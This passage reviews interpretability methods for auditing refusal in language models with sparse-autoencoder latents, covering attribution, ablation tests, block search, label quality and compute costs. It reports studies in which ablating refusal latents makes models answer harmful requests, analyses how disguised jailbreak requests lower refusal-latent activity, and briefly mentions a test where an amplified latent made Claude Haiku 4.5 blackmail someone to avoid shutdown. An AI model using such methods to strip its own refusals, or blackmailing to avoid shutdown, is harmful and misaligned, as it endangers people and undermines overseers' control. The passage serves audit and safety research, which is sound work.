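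The choice of dictionary also matters. Yeo and colleagues used dictionaries trained on base models. When they continued training five of the Gemma dictionaries on conversations, the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and its reconstruction rose from 0.86 to 0.98.

### Difference in activation

Instead of comparing directions, an auditor can run the model on harmful and harmless requests and look for latents whose activity differs. Joad and colleagues did this with a refusal score computed on the last token before the answer. They kept the ten best latents for each kind of refusal on each layer, after trying lists of 1 to 15. Shorter lists gave unstable results and longer ones let in noise. By contrast, He and colleagues used a single harmful request, answered with a refusal, and looked for latents that were active often and strongly on the words of the refusal. One example can't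 separate a latent for refusing from a latent for apologies, so this list needs more testing.

An auditor who has two versions of a model can choose candidate latents by comparing them. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes earlier work at OpenAI that compared a model before and after a harmful round of fine-tuning and kept the latents whose activity had changed most.

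All these scores are correlations, so a high-scoring latent may have no effect on the answer. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning rather than refusal. They picked latents that were more active on reasoning than on other text, then inserted a few words associated with those latents into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated 45–90% of the latents, so many of them were probably responding to vocabulary.

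*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) ranked the latents of a small model by activation difference and by two measures of similarity to the refusal direction. The rankings produced several candidates, but only one produced the opening word of the refusal, and the causal effect came from that word.

A bad shortlist can also make an intervention look more informative than it is. When Yeo and colleagues changed the latents chosen by activation difference, Gemma's accuracy on a set of school maths problems fell from 62% to 23%. Changing latents from lists made in other ways lowered it by less than five points. If a model can no longer do arithmetic, a change in its refusals provides little evidence about how it refuses.

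Theory also gives a reason to distrust correlations. Suppose two numbers in the residual stream always rise and fall together, and the answer depends only on the second. The first will correlate perfectly with the answer, but changing it alone will not affect the answer. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give this example and prove a general version. If an intervention pushes activations in a direction along which they never vary on ordinary requests, no statistic computed from ordinary activations and outputs can determine the size or even the sign of its effect. The auditor has to examine how the network responds to a change, which gradients measure.

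### Attribution

Attribution starts from a number $m$ that measures refusal, such as the probability that the answer begins with "I", as in "I can't help with that". Let $z_i$ be the strength of latent $i$ and $d_i$ its direction. If an intervention changes the strength to $z_i'$, the estimated change in $m$ is

$$\hat{\Delta}_i = (z_i' - z_i)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i} = (z_i' - z_i)\; d_i^{T}\,\nabla_x m,$$

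where $\nabla_x m$ is the gradient of $m$ with respect to the residual stream. For an ablation, $z_i'$ is zero. Take the toy latent from earlier, with direction (0.8, 0.6) and strength 5.3, and suppose the gradient is (0.05, 0.02). The dot product is 0.052, so ablating the latent should lower $m$ by 5.3 × 0.052, or about 0.28.

All latents on a layer share the same gradient, and one backward pass computes it for every layer. After that, each latent needs only a dot product. The two forward passes supply its original and replacement strengths. A wider dictionary adds some arithmetic because the SAE computes more strengths, but it doesn't require more runs of the model.

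Model size isn't much of an obstacle either. For a model with 70 billion parameters and a request of 100 tokens, the three passes take about 4 × 10¹³ operations, or a tenth of a second at the speed assumed for training dictionaries. It is harder to get the weights, enough memory for a backward pass, and dictionaries for the relevant layers.

Most latents drop out immediately. If a latent has the same strength in both forward passes, its score is zero. In the dictionaries with 425,984 latents, only about 10,700 to 31,100 had a nonzero score on any one example, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*

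Guo and colleagues compared attribution with interventions in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. When ablating a latent had any effect, attribution predicted its sign correctly in 91–97% of cases. A linear probe was right in only 17–35%, which is worse than chance, partly because it read only the last token and often predicted no change, which counted as wrong.

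In one of their examples, chosen afterwards as an illustration, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that an activation-based method ranked first hardly changed that probability, while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Attribution predicted both results closely. None of the tasks involved refusal.

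### Where attribution goes wrong

The formula assumes that $m$ changes linearly with the latent's strength. This assumption can fail badly when a model is almost certain to refuse. Suppose the probability of refusal is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is a score to which many latents contribute. At $s = 6$ the model refuses with probability 0.998. Ablating a latent that contributes 5 would lower the probability to 0.73, a drop of 0.27. The formula predicts a drop of only 0.012, less than a twentieth of the true effect, because the curve is nearly flat at $s = 6$. Audits are especially prone to this error because models refuse the most blatant requests with near certainty.

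A common remedy is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between the original strength and the new one. Yeo and colleagues used ten points, so the calculation takes roughly ten times as long. In this toy case the auditor could also measure $s$ instead of the probability, which would make the estimate exact.

Estimated effects can also be too large. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared estimated and true effects for connections between a model's components. On average, the estimates were about twice the true effects, and they explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects.

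Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, made the same comparison for components such as attention heads, in models with up to 9 billion parameters. The average error on the five most important components, as a share of the range of true effects, varied from 7% to 69% across 14 pairings of model and task. The task mattered at least as much as model size. For Llama-3.1-8B, the error was 20% on completing a sentence with the right name and 53% on recalling a fact. In GPT-2, attribution ranked one attention head 27th when its true rank was 7th, so a list of the top 20 would have left it out.

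Most of the error came from the way later layers respond to the change. Zhang and Wang therefore add the next term of the Taylor series. If $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of $m$, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla m \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{T} H \delta.$$

The correction takes one more backward pass per component, so it is applied only where the second term is large compared with the first. With the change split into five steps, the correction cut Llama's error from 20% to 3.5% on the naming task, but only from 53% to 49% on factual recall.

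Single latents may be an easier case. In two layers of GPT-2 Small, Zhang and Wang compared estimated and true effects for about 2,500 latents per layer and found correlations above 0.999 even without the correction. This is probably because one latent is a small part of the residual stream, so a linear estimate fits the effect of changing it well. The estimate may not hold for large interventions. Guo and colleagues found that attribution still predicted the effect well when they pushed along a latent's direction by about its highest observed activation, but at five times that amount the estimate was off by more than half the true effect for most latents.

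For refusal, the choice of $m$ may be a bigger problem than the approximation. A refusal runs over many words, and $m$ usually measures only the first. Yeo and colleagues found that attribution on its own often picked irrelevant latents in Gemma, such as ones for creativity or programming syntax. An exact calculation of the same quantity might well have picked them too, since they could affect the first word without affecting the decision to refuse. *Finding features causally upstream of refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025) avoids choosing a word by taking the gradient of the refusal direction with respect to activations in earlier layers. For a request about hugging, the most influential latent was one for sexual content. This approach can find indirect causes that similarity misses, but only those that act through the refusal direction.

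### Separate latents for harm and for refusal

Yeo and colleagues got better results by combining similarity with attribution. They kept the ten most similar latents on each layer, which left 260 candidates in Gemma-2-2B and 320 in Llama-3.1-8B, and then ranked these by attribution. They tested the top-ranked latents on 300 harmful requests from three benchmarks, counting how often the model complied. The combined method worked on both models, while similarity alone worked only on Llama and attribution alone mostly did badly. The side effects were small in Gemma, which lost two points on maths problems. Llama kept its maths score but lost four points on a science test, more than it lost when they erased the whole refusal direction.

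To separate harm latents from refusal latents, the team made a shortlist of latents for each of seven categories of harmful request, such as fraud and physical harm. Seven latents in Gemma and ten in Llama were on every list. The team reasoned that a general refusal mechanism should appear in every category, so they treated these shared latents as refusal latents and the rest as harm latents. Intervening on the shared latents weakened refusal more than intervening on a category's own latents, even for requests in that category. In Llama, intervening on a category's own latents alone had almost no effect.

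The division is only approximate. Some of the "harm" latents were on the lists for several categories and responded to broad subjects such as violence, legal terms or consequences. Yeo and colleagues suspect a longer chain in the model, from harm through legality and consequences to refusal.

They tested the link between the two groups by suppressing the harm latents and measuring the refusal latents at the end of the request, where the refusal latents are most active. For comparison, they suppressed random sets containing 100 times as many latents.

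| | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in refusal latents' activity, harm latents suppressed | 48% | 51% |
| The same, random latents suppressed | 5% | 19% |
| Fall in the probability of opening with "I", harm latents suppressed | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| The same, random latents suppressed | 0.06 | 0.04 |

This is good evidence that harm latents act on refusal latents. The evidence is weaker for Llama, where random latents had more than a third as much effect. About half of the refusal latents' activity remained in both models, so there must be other causes, which the shortlist may have missed. The intervention also pushed strengths below zero, which never happens in normal use.

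The same latents help explain some jailbreaks. The team took harmful requests reworded to look innocent and had GPT-4o make them openly harmful again. They then compared the pairs in which the model answered the disguised version but refused the open one. In Gemma, refusal latents were 73% less active on the disguised version and harm latents 49% less. In Llama the figures were 40% and 10%, so its harm latents stayed almost as active even though it answered the request. When the model refused the disguised version, refusal latents were only 18% less active in Gemma and 10% less in Llama. These comparisons cover a minority of the requests, because Gemma refused only 38% of GPT-4o's openly harmful versions and Llama 42%.

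Finally, Yeo and colleagues tested whether refusal latents help a classifier with unfamiliar requests. Using plainly harmful and harmless requests, they trained one linear probe on the full activations and another on the refusal latents alone. They tested both probes on disguised harmful requests that the model had answered. Accuracy on these requests rose from 0.52 with the full activations to 0.85 with the latents in Gemma, and from 0.03 to 0.66 in Llama.

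The team counted a disguised request as correctly classified when the probe called it harmless, because the model had treated it as harmless. The scores therefore measure how well the probes predicted whether the model would refuse. Llama's full-activation probe scored only 0.03 because it called 97% of the disguised requests harmful, which they were. It was much better than Llama's other probe at catching harmful requests, and the refusal latents are useful mainly for predicting what the model will do.

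### What labels cost and how good they are

The latents on a shortlist are identified only by number until someone describes them. Dictionaries contain far too many latents for people to label by hand, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built a pipeline that first runs the SAE on 10 million tokens of web text. For each latent, a model then reads 40 short excerpts in which the latent is active, with the relevant words marked, and writes a brief description of what the excerpts have in common.

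The choice of excerpts affects the label. Many pipelines use only the excerpts that activate a latent most strongly. Paulo and colleagues found that this gives precise labels that often don't cover weaker activations, while excerpts from the whole range can give labels too vague to be useful. Some latents have hardly any excerpts. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma-2-9B, 15% were never active in the 10 million tokens and another 15% were active at most 200 times. Latents for refusing requests could easily be among them, because web text contains few refusals.

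Another model then scores the label by trying to use it. In detection, the scorer uses the label to predict which excerpts in a mix activate the latent. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the marked words in each excerpt are the ones that activate the latent. In simulation, it predicts how strongly the latent activates on each token. Embedding scoring instead compares the label with each excerpt numerically. The table shows Paulo and colleagues' estimates for these methods, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer for the first three. It also shows how well each method agreed with human ratings of 81 labels, where 1 means the rankings agree perfectly.

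| Method | Cost per million latents | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $5,900 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | $6,800 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | $36,000 or more | 0.60 |
| Embedding | $500 | 0.32 |

They put the cost of writing labels at only $200 per million, far less than the cost of checking them. At those prices, labelling all 5.2 million latents of Qwen3.5-27B would cost about $1,000, and scoring the labels by detection would cost about $31,000. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports higher costs, with $5 spent on labelling 540 latents and $45 on scoring the labels. At that rate, the same dictionaries would cost almost half a million dollars, but an auditor with a shortlist of 300 latents would pay less than $30. The expense matters only to someone who wants to read the whole dictionary, for example to argue that it contains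 nothing dangerous.

However, a good score for a single latent may be unreliable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated the scoring with different text collections, random samples of excerpts, labelling models and wordings of the label. These choices affected scores more than the type of SAE did in both models they studied, which had 160 million and 8 billion parameters. Average scores stayed fairly stable, but the scores of individual latents varied. With detection or simulation, the ten best-labelled latents in one random sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Fuzzing, which agreed best with people in the earlier study, was unreliable under every kind of variation. Auditors should therefore score the latents they rely on several times, with fresh excerpts.

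### Why a label does not reveal an effect

An auditor of refusal needs to know what a latent does, but even a correct label only describes when the latent is active, and the two can differ. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each latent an input score for how well it matches the text that activates it and an output score for how well it matches its effect on the model's output. Latents with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively poor at it, even when they seemed relevant to the subject. Paulo and colleagues likewise found a slight tendency for latents with poor labels to have effects that were easier to describe.

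In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Anthropic, May 2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two cross-layer transcoder latents that were both active on the word "green". The two had similar top-activating texts and directly promoted similar output words. When the researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing one latent changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other had no effect.

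The two latents differed in which later latents they influenced. The ineffective one fed into latents for the hexadecimal codes that programmers use for colours, while the effective one fed into latents for naming colours, including one that makes the model write "green". The researchers therefore asked the model for the hexadecimal code of green, and suppressing the previously ineffective latent changed the answer to the code for blue.

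Goel and colleagues find these connections by calculating how strongly each latent feeds into each later one and weighting the result by how often the two are active together. The weighting favours connections that matter on real text over those that look strong in the calculation but link latents that are rarely active together.

They then checked whether this information helps to pick the right latent. They collected ten groups of three to five latents that looked alike, where suppressing only one member of each group changed the model's answer to a particular prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the members of each group from most to least likely to be that one. To cancel out any preference for a position in the list, the researchers repeated the ranking with the right latent in each position twice. The score was

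$$\frac{\text{rank of the right latent} - 1}{\text{number of candidates} - 1},$$

which is 0 for a perfect ranking and averages 0.5 for random guessing.

| What Claude saw about each latent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the output words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Given only the top texts, the usual basis for labels, Claude did little better than chance. Given all the available information, it would rank the right latent in a group of five between second and third on average. That is an improvement, but an auditor would still have to test several candidates.

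The experiment was also very small. If the right latent in one of the ten groups moved from last place to first, the average would change by 0.1, about as much as the whole improvement. The groups were designed to be hard, so labels may work better on candidates that differ more. Goel and colleagues ask readers to treat the results like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting.

They also tried the method in a safety test in which a model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses. Several latents seemed to be about desperation, but only one made the model blackmail someone when amplified. That latent was also the only one whose connections suggested acting on desperation, while the others connected to latents for discussing it.

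Refusal latents can have equally misleading labels. One latent that Yeo and colleagues list for Llama has a label about advertising and promotional content, so a search of the labels for "refusal" would have missed it. For this reason, they measure a latent's effect before reading its label.

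## Testing which latents cause refusal, and what the search costs

An auditor with a shortlist of latents still has to show that they affect refusal. The direct way is to remove them and see whether the model's answers change. A single test takes little work, but finding the right latents is much harder, because a model can have hundreds of thousands of them and some matter only in combination.

### The ablation test

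The usual test subtracts a set of latents $S$ from the residual stream and lets the model continue from there. If $z_i$ is a latent's strength and $d_i$ its direction, the new activation is

$$\tilde{x} = x - \sum_{i \in S} z_i d_i.$$

This is the same as rebuilding the activation without the latents in $S$ and then adding back the reconstruction error. Later studies took the method from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which used it, among other things, to remove latents that a person had judged irrelevant to a classifier's task.

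Without the reconstruction error, the model would run on the SAE's approximation, and its answers might change before the auditor ablates any latents. But if the error is kept, ablating latents doesn't remove what it contains. In the Gemma-2-2B dictionaries that *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examines, the error accounted for 6% of the variance at the first layer and 53% at layer 22. If part of the refusal mechanism lies in that 53%, the model may still refuse after the auditor has ablated every relevant latent.

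The auditor also has to ablate a latent at every token where it is active, not just the last one. Guo and colleagues found 548 cases in which ablating a latent had a noticeable effect, and in 213 of them the latent was never active on the last token. Ablating some latents should make refusal more likely, because in *Finding features causally upstream of refusal*, latents that pointed strongly against refusal seemed to represent the request as harmless.

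Removing any set of latents does some damage, so the test needs a control. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) compares each chosen set with 20 random sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly their latents are active. Across 12 combinations of task and SAE type, ablating the chosen latents lowered accuracy by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points, beyond what the matched sets would explain. Unmatched random latents are a weaker control because many of them may hardly have been active.

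### Measuring the change in refusal

The quickest measure of refusal is the probability that the answer begins with "I", which takes one forward pass to compute. But it covers only the first word, so an auditor who wants to know whether the model refused has to let it write an answer and have a person or another model judge it.

Even when a language model judges the answers, it needs more than two categories. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), a language model sorted Gemma-2-9B's answers into formal refusals, deflections that change the subject or the framing, and neither. One ablation lowered formal refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 75%, but deflections accounted for 15 of those 25 points. On another set of requests, formal refusals fell from 65% to 40% while deflections rose from 35% to 50%. An auditor who searched only for "I cannot" would have counted most of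 these deflections as successes.

Garbled output causes a similar error, because a search for refusal phrases finds none and counts the nonsense as compliance. Some studies therefore use a classifier that checks whether the answer contains the harmful content requested.

Writing and judging whole answers takes more computation than finding the probability of "I". If a request has 100 tokens, an answer has 200, and the judge has 8 billion parameters, it takes about 12 times as many operations for Gemma-2-2B. For a model with 70 billion parameters, it takes about three times as many, because the judge is small by comparison. The difference in running time is larger, because a model writes its answer one token at a time, which uses a GPU inefficiently.

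Detecting small effects also requires many answers. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) ran an ablation test on Llama 3.3 70B, though for a different behaviour. They pushed the model off topic by amplifying an unrelated latent, and counted how often it interrupted itself and started again. Setting 26 latents to zero lowered the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, while ablating random latents didn't lower it. They judged almost 4,900 answers in each condition, so the 1.9-point difference has a standard error of about 0.5 points. With 100 answers in each condition, the standard error would have been 3.5 points, too large to detect the effect.

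The experiment shows that causal tests are possible in a model with 70 billion parameters once there is a shortlist of latents. McKenzie and colleagues made their shortlist by comparing the latents active when answers matched their questions with those active when the answers didn't match.

### A three-stage search for refusal latents

The most thorough published search for refusal latents is in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* by Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), which appeared at AAAI in 2026. They used 861 harmful requests to search the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B for sets of latents whose ablation would make the model answer.

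In the first stage, the team collected candidate latents. For each layer, they took the latents most similar to the refusal direction and enlarged this pool in steps until ablating all of it made the model answer the request. They left out the first layers, where ablation mostly produced garbled text.

The second stage prunes the pool, starting with every candidate ablated. It restores the candidates in random blocks of five and measures how much each restoration changes the probability of "I", relative to its previous value. If the change reaches a threshold, the block goes on the list. The team tried eight thresholds with three random seeds and kept only latents that appeared on the list with all three seeds.

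The third stage looks for latents that interact with those already on the list. It uses a factorization machine, a statistical model that predicts an outcome from single variables and pairs of variables:

$$\hat{y} = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i + \sum_{i<j} \langle v_i, v_j \rangle z_i z_j.$$

Each latent has a vector $v_i$ of 20 numbers, and the interaction between two latents is the dot product of their vectors. For 900,000 latents, this requires fitting 18 million numbers instead of about 400 billion separate weights for all pairs. The team trained the model to tell 521 harmful requests from 521 harmless ones, then added to the list the latents whose vectors most resembled those already on it.

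The paper reports the results without ablation as counts and most of the later ones as fractions, so the table gives both.

| | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests answered without ablation | 4 (0.5%) | 71 (8%) |
| Requests answered after the second stage | about 284 (33%) | about 603 (70%) |
| Latents on the list | 2,538 | 110 |
| Listed latents that were inactive | 1,656 | 77 |
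| Requests answered when only the active ones are ablated | 103 (12%) | 372 (43%) |
| Requests answered after the third stage | about 267 (31%) | about 491 (57%) |
| Latents after the third stage | 2,702 | 556 |

For comparison, Prakash and colleagues ablated the same number of randomly chosen active latents on each request. Llama then answered none of the requests and Gemma answered five. With a simpler rule, which selects latents active on at least a certain number of tokens, Gemma answered at most 10% and Llama at most 7%, though Llama already answered 8% with no intervention. So the listed latents clearly affect refusal.

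The share of refusals they explain is less clear. The team searched for latents separately for each request and tested each set on the request it came from. The 70% for Llama is therefore the share of requests for which the search succeeded, and a fixed set of latents might do much worse on new requests. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* gives a case from another task, in which Gemma-2-2B has to complete a sentence with the right name. Ablating the 256 latents shared by most examples left accuracy at 100%, although ablating each example's own most important latents made the right name far less likely.

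The lists are also longer than they need to be. Testing latents in blocks of five saves runs, but an irrelevant latent can get onto the list by sharing a block with a relevant one. Requiring three seeds to agree removes most of these if relevant latents are rare. If one in ten candidate latents is relevant, an irrelevant one has a 34% chance of sharing a block with a relevant one in a single seed, and a 4% chance of doing so in all three. If three in ten are relevant, the chances are 76% and 44%.

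The totals of 2,538 and 110 depend heavily on pool size. Gemma's pool had at most 2,800 latents, 200 on each of 14 layers, so about nine in ten passed the test for at least one request. For Llama, the team stopped at ten per layer because even that produced degenerate answers. The listed latents come from 11 layers, which would make a pool of 110, so apparently every candidate passed for at least one request. The difference between the totals is therefore weak evidence that refusal is spread over more latents in one model than in the other.

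Ablation also has side effects, especially in Llama. Prakash and colleagues describe the resulting increase in cross-entropy, the standard loss for predicting the next token, as slight. That is fair for Gemma, whose loss on web text rose from 3.40 to 3.55, but Llama's rose from 2.46 to 3.35. This is like going from 12 equally likely next tokens to 29, while erasing the refusal direction left the loss at 2.46. The ablation clearly removed much more than refusal, although Llama could evidently still write coherently about the test requests, since the judge counted only harmful answers.

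The third stage is the hardest to interpret. Ablating only the latents it added made Llama answer 330 of the 372 requests that had worked with active latents, but made Gemma answer only eight. In Llama, this ablation also switched off 12% of the active latents already on the list and weakened the rest by 81% on average, so the new latents probably act on the old ones. But the factorization machine was trained on the difference between harmful and harmless requests, not on the results of ablations. The interactions it found may therefore reflect characteristics of harmful requests rather than how the model refuses them.

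Prakash and colleagues argue that the interactions are real because latents chosen with a linear probe worked on only 101 requests in Llama. But they used the factorization machine to pick the latents most similar to ones already known to matter, and the probe to pick those with the largest weights. The advantage of starting from known latents might explain much of the difference in results.

### What the refusal latents seem to represent

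Prakash and colleagues write that most of the listed latents, in both models, have labels about programming and punctuation. In their own count for Llama, however, only 22 of 110 labels concern punctuation and 4 concern programming. Another 14 concern harm, violence, safety or sex, and 59 fit no category. In Gemma, a keyword search of thousands of labels found 436 about programming, 182 about law and 76 about harm.

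The team suggests that the texts used for labelling may have been unsuitable, or that the latents may represent general grammatical structure. A third possible explanation is block testing, which lets irrelevant latents through. In any case, someone reading the labels would not have guessed that these latents affect refusal.

The team also compared labels with human judgement. They sorted Llama's latents into five kinds of unsafe request, such as privacy violations or misinformation, based on which requests activated each one. Three people then sorted them using the labels and the top-activating texts. The two methods agreed on only 13.42% of the latents.

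The comparison covered 70 latents, including 30 random ones that the search hadn't selected. A latent counted as belonging to a category if it was active at all on requests of that kind. This criterion is very loose, and 15 of the 23 random latents that were active on any category were active on all five. Much of the disagreement could come from the criterion, so the figure doesn't mean that 87% of the refusal latents are uninterpretable.

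Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two model sizes, that the search takes thousands of forward passes, and that a retrained SAE may share only about 30% of its latents with the original.

### Latents that stay silent until others are removed

Most of the listed latents were inactive on the requests, meaning their strength was zero. When the team took these latents off the list, the number of requests answered fell from about 603 to 372 for Llama and from about 284 to 103 for Gemma. Ablating a latent that is already at zero should do nothing, so ablating the active latents must have switched some of the inactive ones on.

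Researchers had already seen something similar in larger components. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes how later parts of the network partly compensate when a researcher removes one attention layer from a model recalling a fact. This makes ablation results hard to interpret, because the components that matter most in the intact model are more likely to be robust to ablation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text, but it was imperfect, noisy and different from head to head.

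The silent latents may not be backups in this sense. In Llama, 74% of them became active on system tokens, and about 97% of those did so on the marker that opens the text. A token's activations in Llama depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the opening marker's activations are the same whatever the user asks. A latent active there can't carry information about the request, although it could still affect how readily the model refuses.

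The switch might be an artefact of the SAE. Some tokens, often the first, have activations far larger than the rest. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that, in three models, about 63 of an SAE's 64 active latents on such tokens were connected with the oversized part of the activation. If Llama's opening marker is such a token, a modest disturbance might be enough to change which latents are active on it.

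The evidence that the silent latents matter is better in Gemma. They became active on many different tokens. When the team amplified them on harmless requests, Gemma first described meditation as potentially harmful, then refused to discuss it at higher strengths. Llama's answers mostly broke down into repetition, with an occasional "no".

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a different account of self-repair. They studied how four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The team varied the signal in those neurons gradually, from its normal value to its opposite, and measured what 81 downstream neurons and directions contributed to the verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a straight line,

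$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. The slope was negative for 52 of the 68. Typically these had opposed the verdict in the intact model, and their opposition shrank as the signal weakened. A true backup would have stayed flat until the signal failed and then risen. On this view, ablation merely removes what a standing counterweight was pushing against.

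An SAE sets every strength below a threshold to zero, so a latent can appear to switch on suddenly even if the activity beneath it changes gradually. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) studies such cases in a 70-million-parameter model, where ablating one latent can change which later latents the SAE selects. So the silent refusal latents might also be counterweights, but Ahmad and colleagues did not test SAE latents or refusal.

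### Counting the forward passes

The Gemma dictionaries have 65,536 latents per layer, so testing every latent on 14 layers one at a time would take about 917,500 forward passes per request. The block search groups at most 2,800 candidates into 560 blocks and tests them at eight thresholds with three seeds, for a maximum of 13,440 forward passes. Attribution takes three passes.

The table estimates the total compute needed to run the same searches on each of four models for one 100-token request. It again assumes that a forward pass takes two floating-point operations per active parameter per token. The times in brackets are for a single GPU running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the speed assumed earlier for training dictionaries.

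| Model (active parameters) | One latent at a time | Block search | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B (2.6 billion) | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ (20 minutes) | 7.0 × 10¹⁵ (17 seconds) | 1.6 × 10¹² (0.004 seconds) |
| Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion) | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ (1 hour) | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ (54 seconds) | 4.8 × 10¹² (0.01 seconds) |
| Llama 3.3 70B (70 billion) | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ (9 hours) | 1.9 × 10¹⁷ (8 minutes) | 4.2 × 10¹³ (0.1 seconds) |
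| Kimi K2 (32 billion) | 5.9 × 10¹⁸ (4 hours) | 8.6 × 10¹⁶ (4 minutes) | 1.9 × 10¹³ (0.05 seconds) |

Audits of agents may involve much longer texts. For a transcript of 20,000 tokens, every figure is 200 times as large. (Gemma-2-2B can't read that much text at once, so its row is only for comparison.)

| Model | One latent at a time | Block search | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.5 × 10¹⁹ (3 days) | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ (1 hour) | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ (1 second) |
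| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.9 × 10²⁰ (8 days) | 4.3 × 10¹⁸ (3 hours) | 9.6 × 10¹⁴ (2 seconds) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.6 × 10²¹ (74 days) | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ (26 hours) | 8.4 × 10¹⁵ (21 seconds) |
| Kimi K2 | 1.2 × 10²¹ (34 days) | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ (12 hours) | 3.8 × 10¹⁵ (10 seconds) |

The number of passes affects the amount of computation most. Testing latents one at a time instead of using attribution multiplies the computation by about 300,000, compared with 27 for going from Gemma-2-2B to Llama 3.3 70B and 200 for going from a short request to a long transcript. A mixture-of-experts model like Kimi K2 needs less computation per pass than the dense Llama model despite having a trillion parameters, but an auditor still needs enough memory to hold them all.

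These rough estimates are probably too low because they leave out the compute for running the SAEs and for comparing tokens with one another in attention, which becomes significant in long texts. Fourteen Gemma SAEs together have 4.2 billion parameters, more than the model itself. For Llama 3.3 70B, the added compute is small if the auditor uses only the one public SAE. That SAE has about 1.1 billion parameters, or 1.5% of the model's total, based on the dimensions listed in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

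The table also applies Gemma's dictionaries to larger models, which would really need more latents. With 131,072 latents on each of its 80 layers, Llama 3.3 70B would have 10.5 million, and testing them one at a time on a single short request would take four days instead of nine hours. At a fixed number of latents per dimension, the number of latents grows with the hidden size $d$ times the number of layers $L$, and the number of parameters grows with $d^2L$. Multiplying the two gives

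$$\text{cost} \propto d^3 L^2,$$

so doubling both $d$ and $L$ makes the model 8 times as large and the exhaustive search 32 times as expensive.

Ablating a silent latent on its own has no effect, so a search for single-latent effects can skip the silent latents, which make up most of the dictionary. In the block search, as Prakash and colleagues describe it, each block stays restored after its test whether or not it goes on the list, so the threshold doesn't affect later tests. One run per seed would therefore serve all eight thresholds and cut the total from 13,440 passes to 1,680.

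In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated every frequently active latent in one layer of Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity rather than text. Testing these 4,065 latents in 20 cells each took 17.7 hours. Eight of the 20 latents with the most downstream effects had no biological label, so a search limited to labelled latents would have missed them.

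### Why single tests miss combinations

Suppose a model refuses if either of two latents is active. Ablating one has no effect because the other is enough, and only ablating both stops the refusal. If $a$ and $b$ are the two strengths, on a scale from 0 to 1, refusal in this toy case is

$$m = 1 - (1-a)(1-b).$$

At $a = b = 1$ the derivative with respect to either latent is zero, so attribution misses both as well.

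Testing pairs would find them, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the pool. A pool of 110 latents has about 6,000 pairs, a pool of 2,800 has 3.9 million, and a pool of 917,500 has 420 billion. Testing 3.9 million pairs on one short request to a model with 70 billion parameters would take a GPU about 38 hours, and testing 420 billion would take over 400 years. If refusal had three such latents instead of two, testing pairs would not be enough.

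Starting with everything ablated, as the block search does, helps only partly. When the search restores the first of the two latents, refusal returns and the latent goes on the list. Restoring the second then changes nothing, so the search discards it. If only the listed latent is ablated, the other can still cause refusal. The search also keeps only latents that are listed under all three seeds. Because the order is random, there is a 75% chance that the same one of the two won't be listed every time, and then neither is kept. This might be one reason the search failed on two-thirds of the requests in Gemma.

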